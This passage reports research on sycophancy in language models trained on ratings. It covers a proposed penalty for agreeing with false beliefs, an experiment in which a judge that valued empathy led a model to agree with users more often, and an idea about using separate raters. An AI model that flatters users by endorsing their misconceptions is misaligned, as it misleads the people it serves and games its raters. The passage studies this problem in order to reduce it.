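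Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose cancelling the raters' bias by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the model at 30% agreement however strong the training. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. This would be difficult in practice because someone has to know which beliefs are false, and raters who share a user's misconception wouldn't know.

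Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. This model inappropriately agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers chose those values because they were likely to encourage agreement, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

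Changing who rates the answers may be more practical. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because she is likely to favour an answer that matches her own belief. A separate rater would share fewer of her mistakes. Developers could test this by having the prompt's writer and a separate rater judge the same answers.
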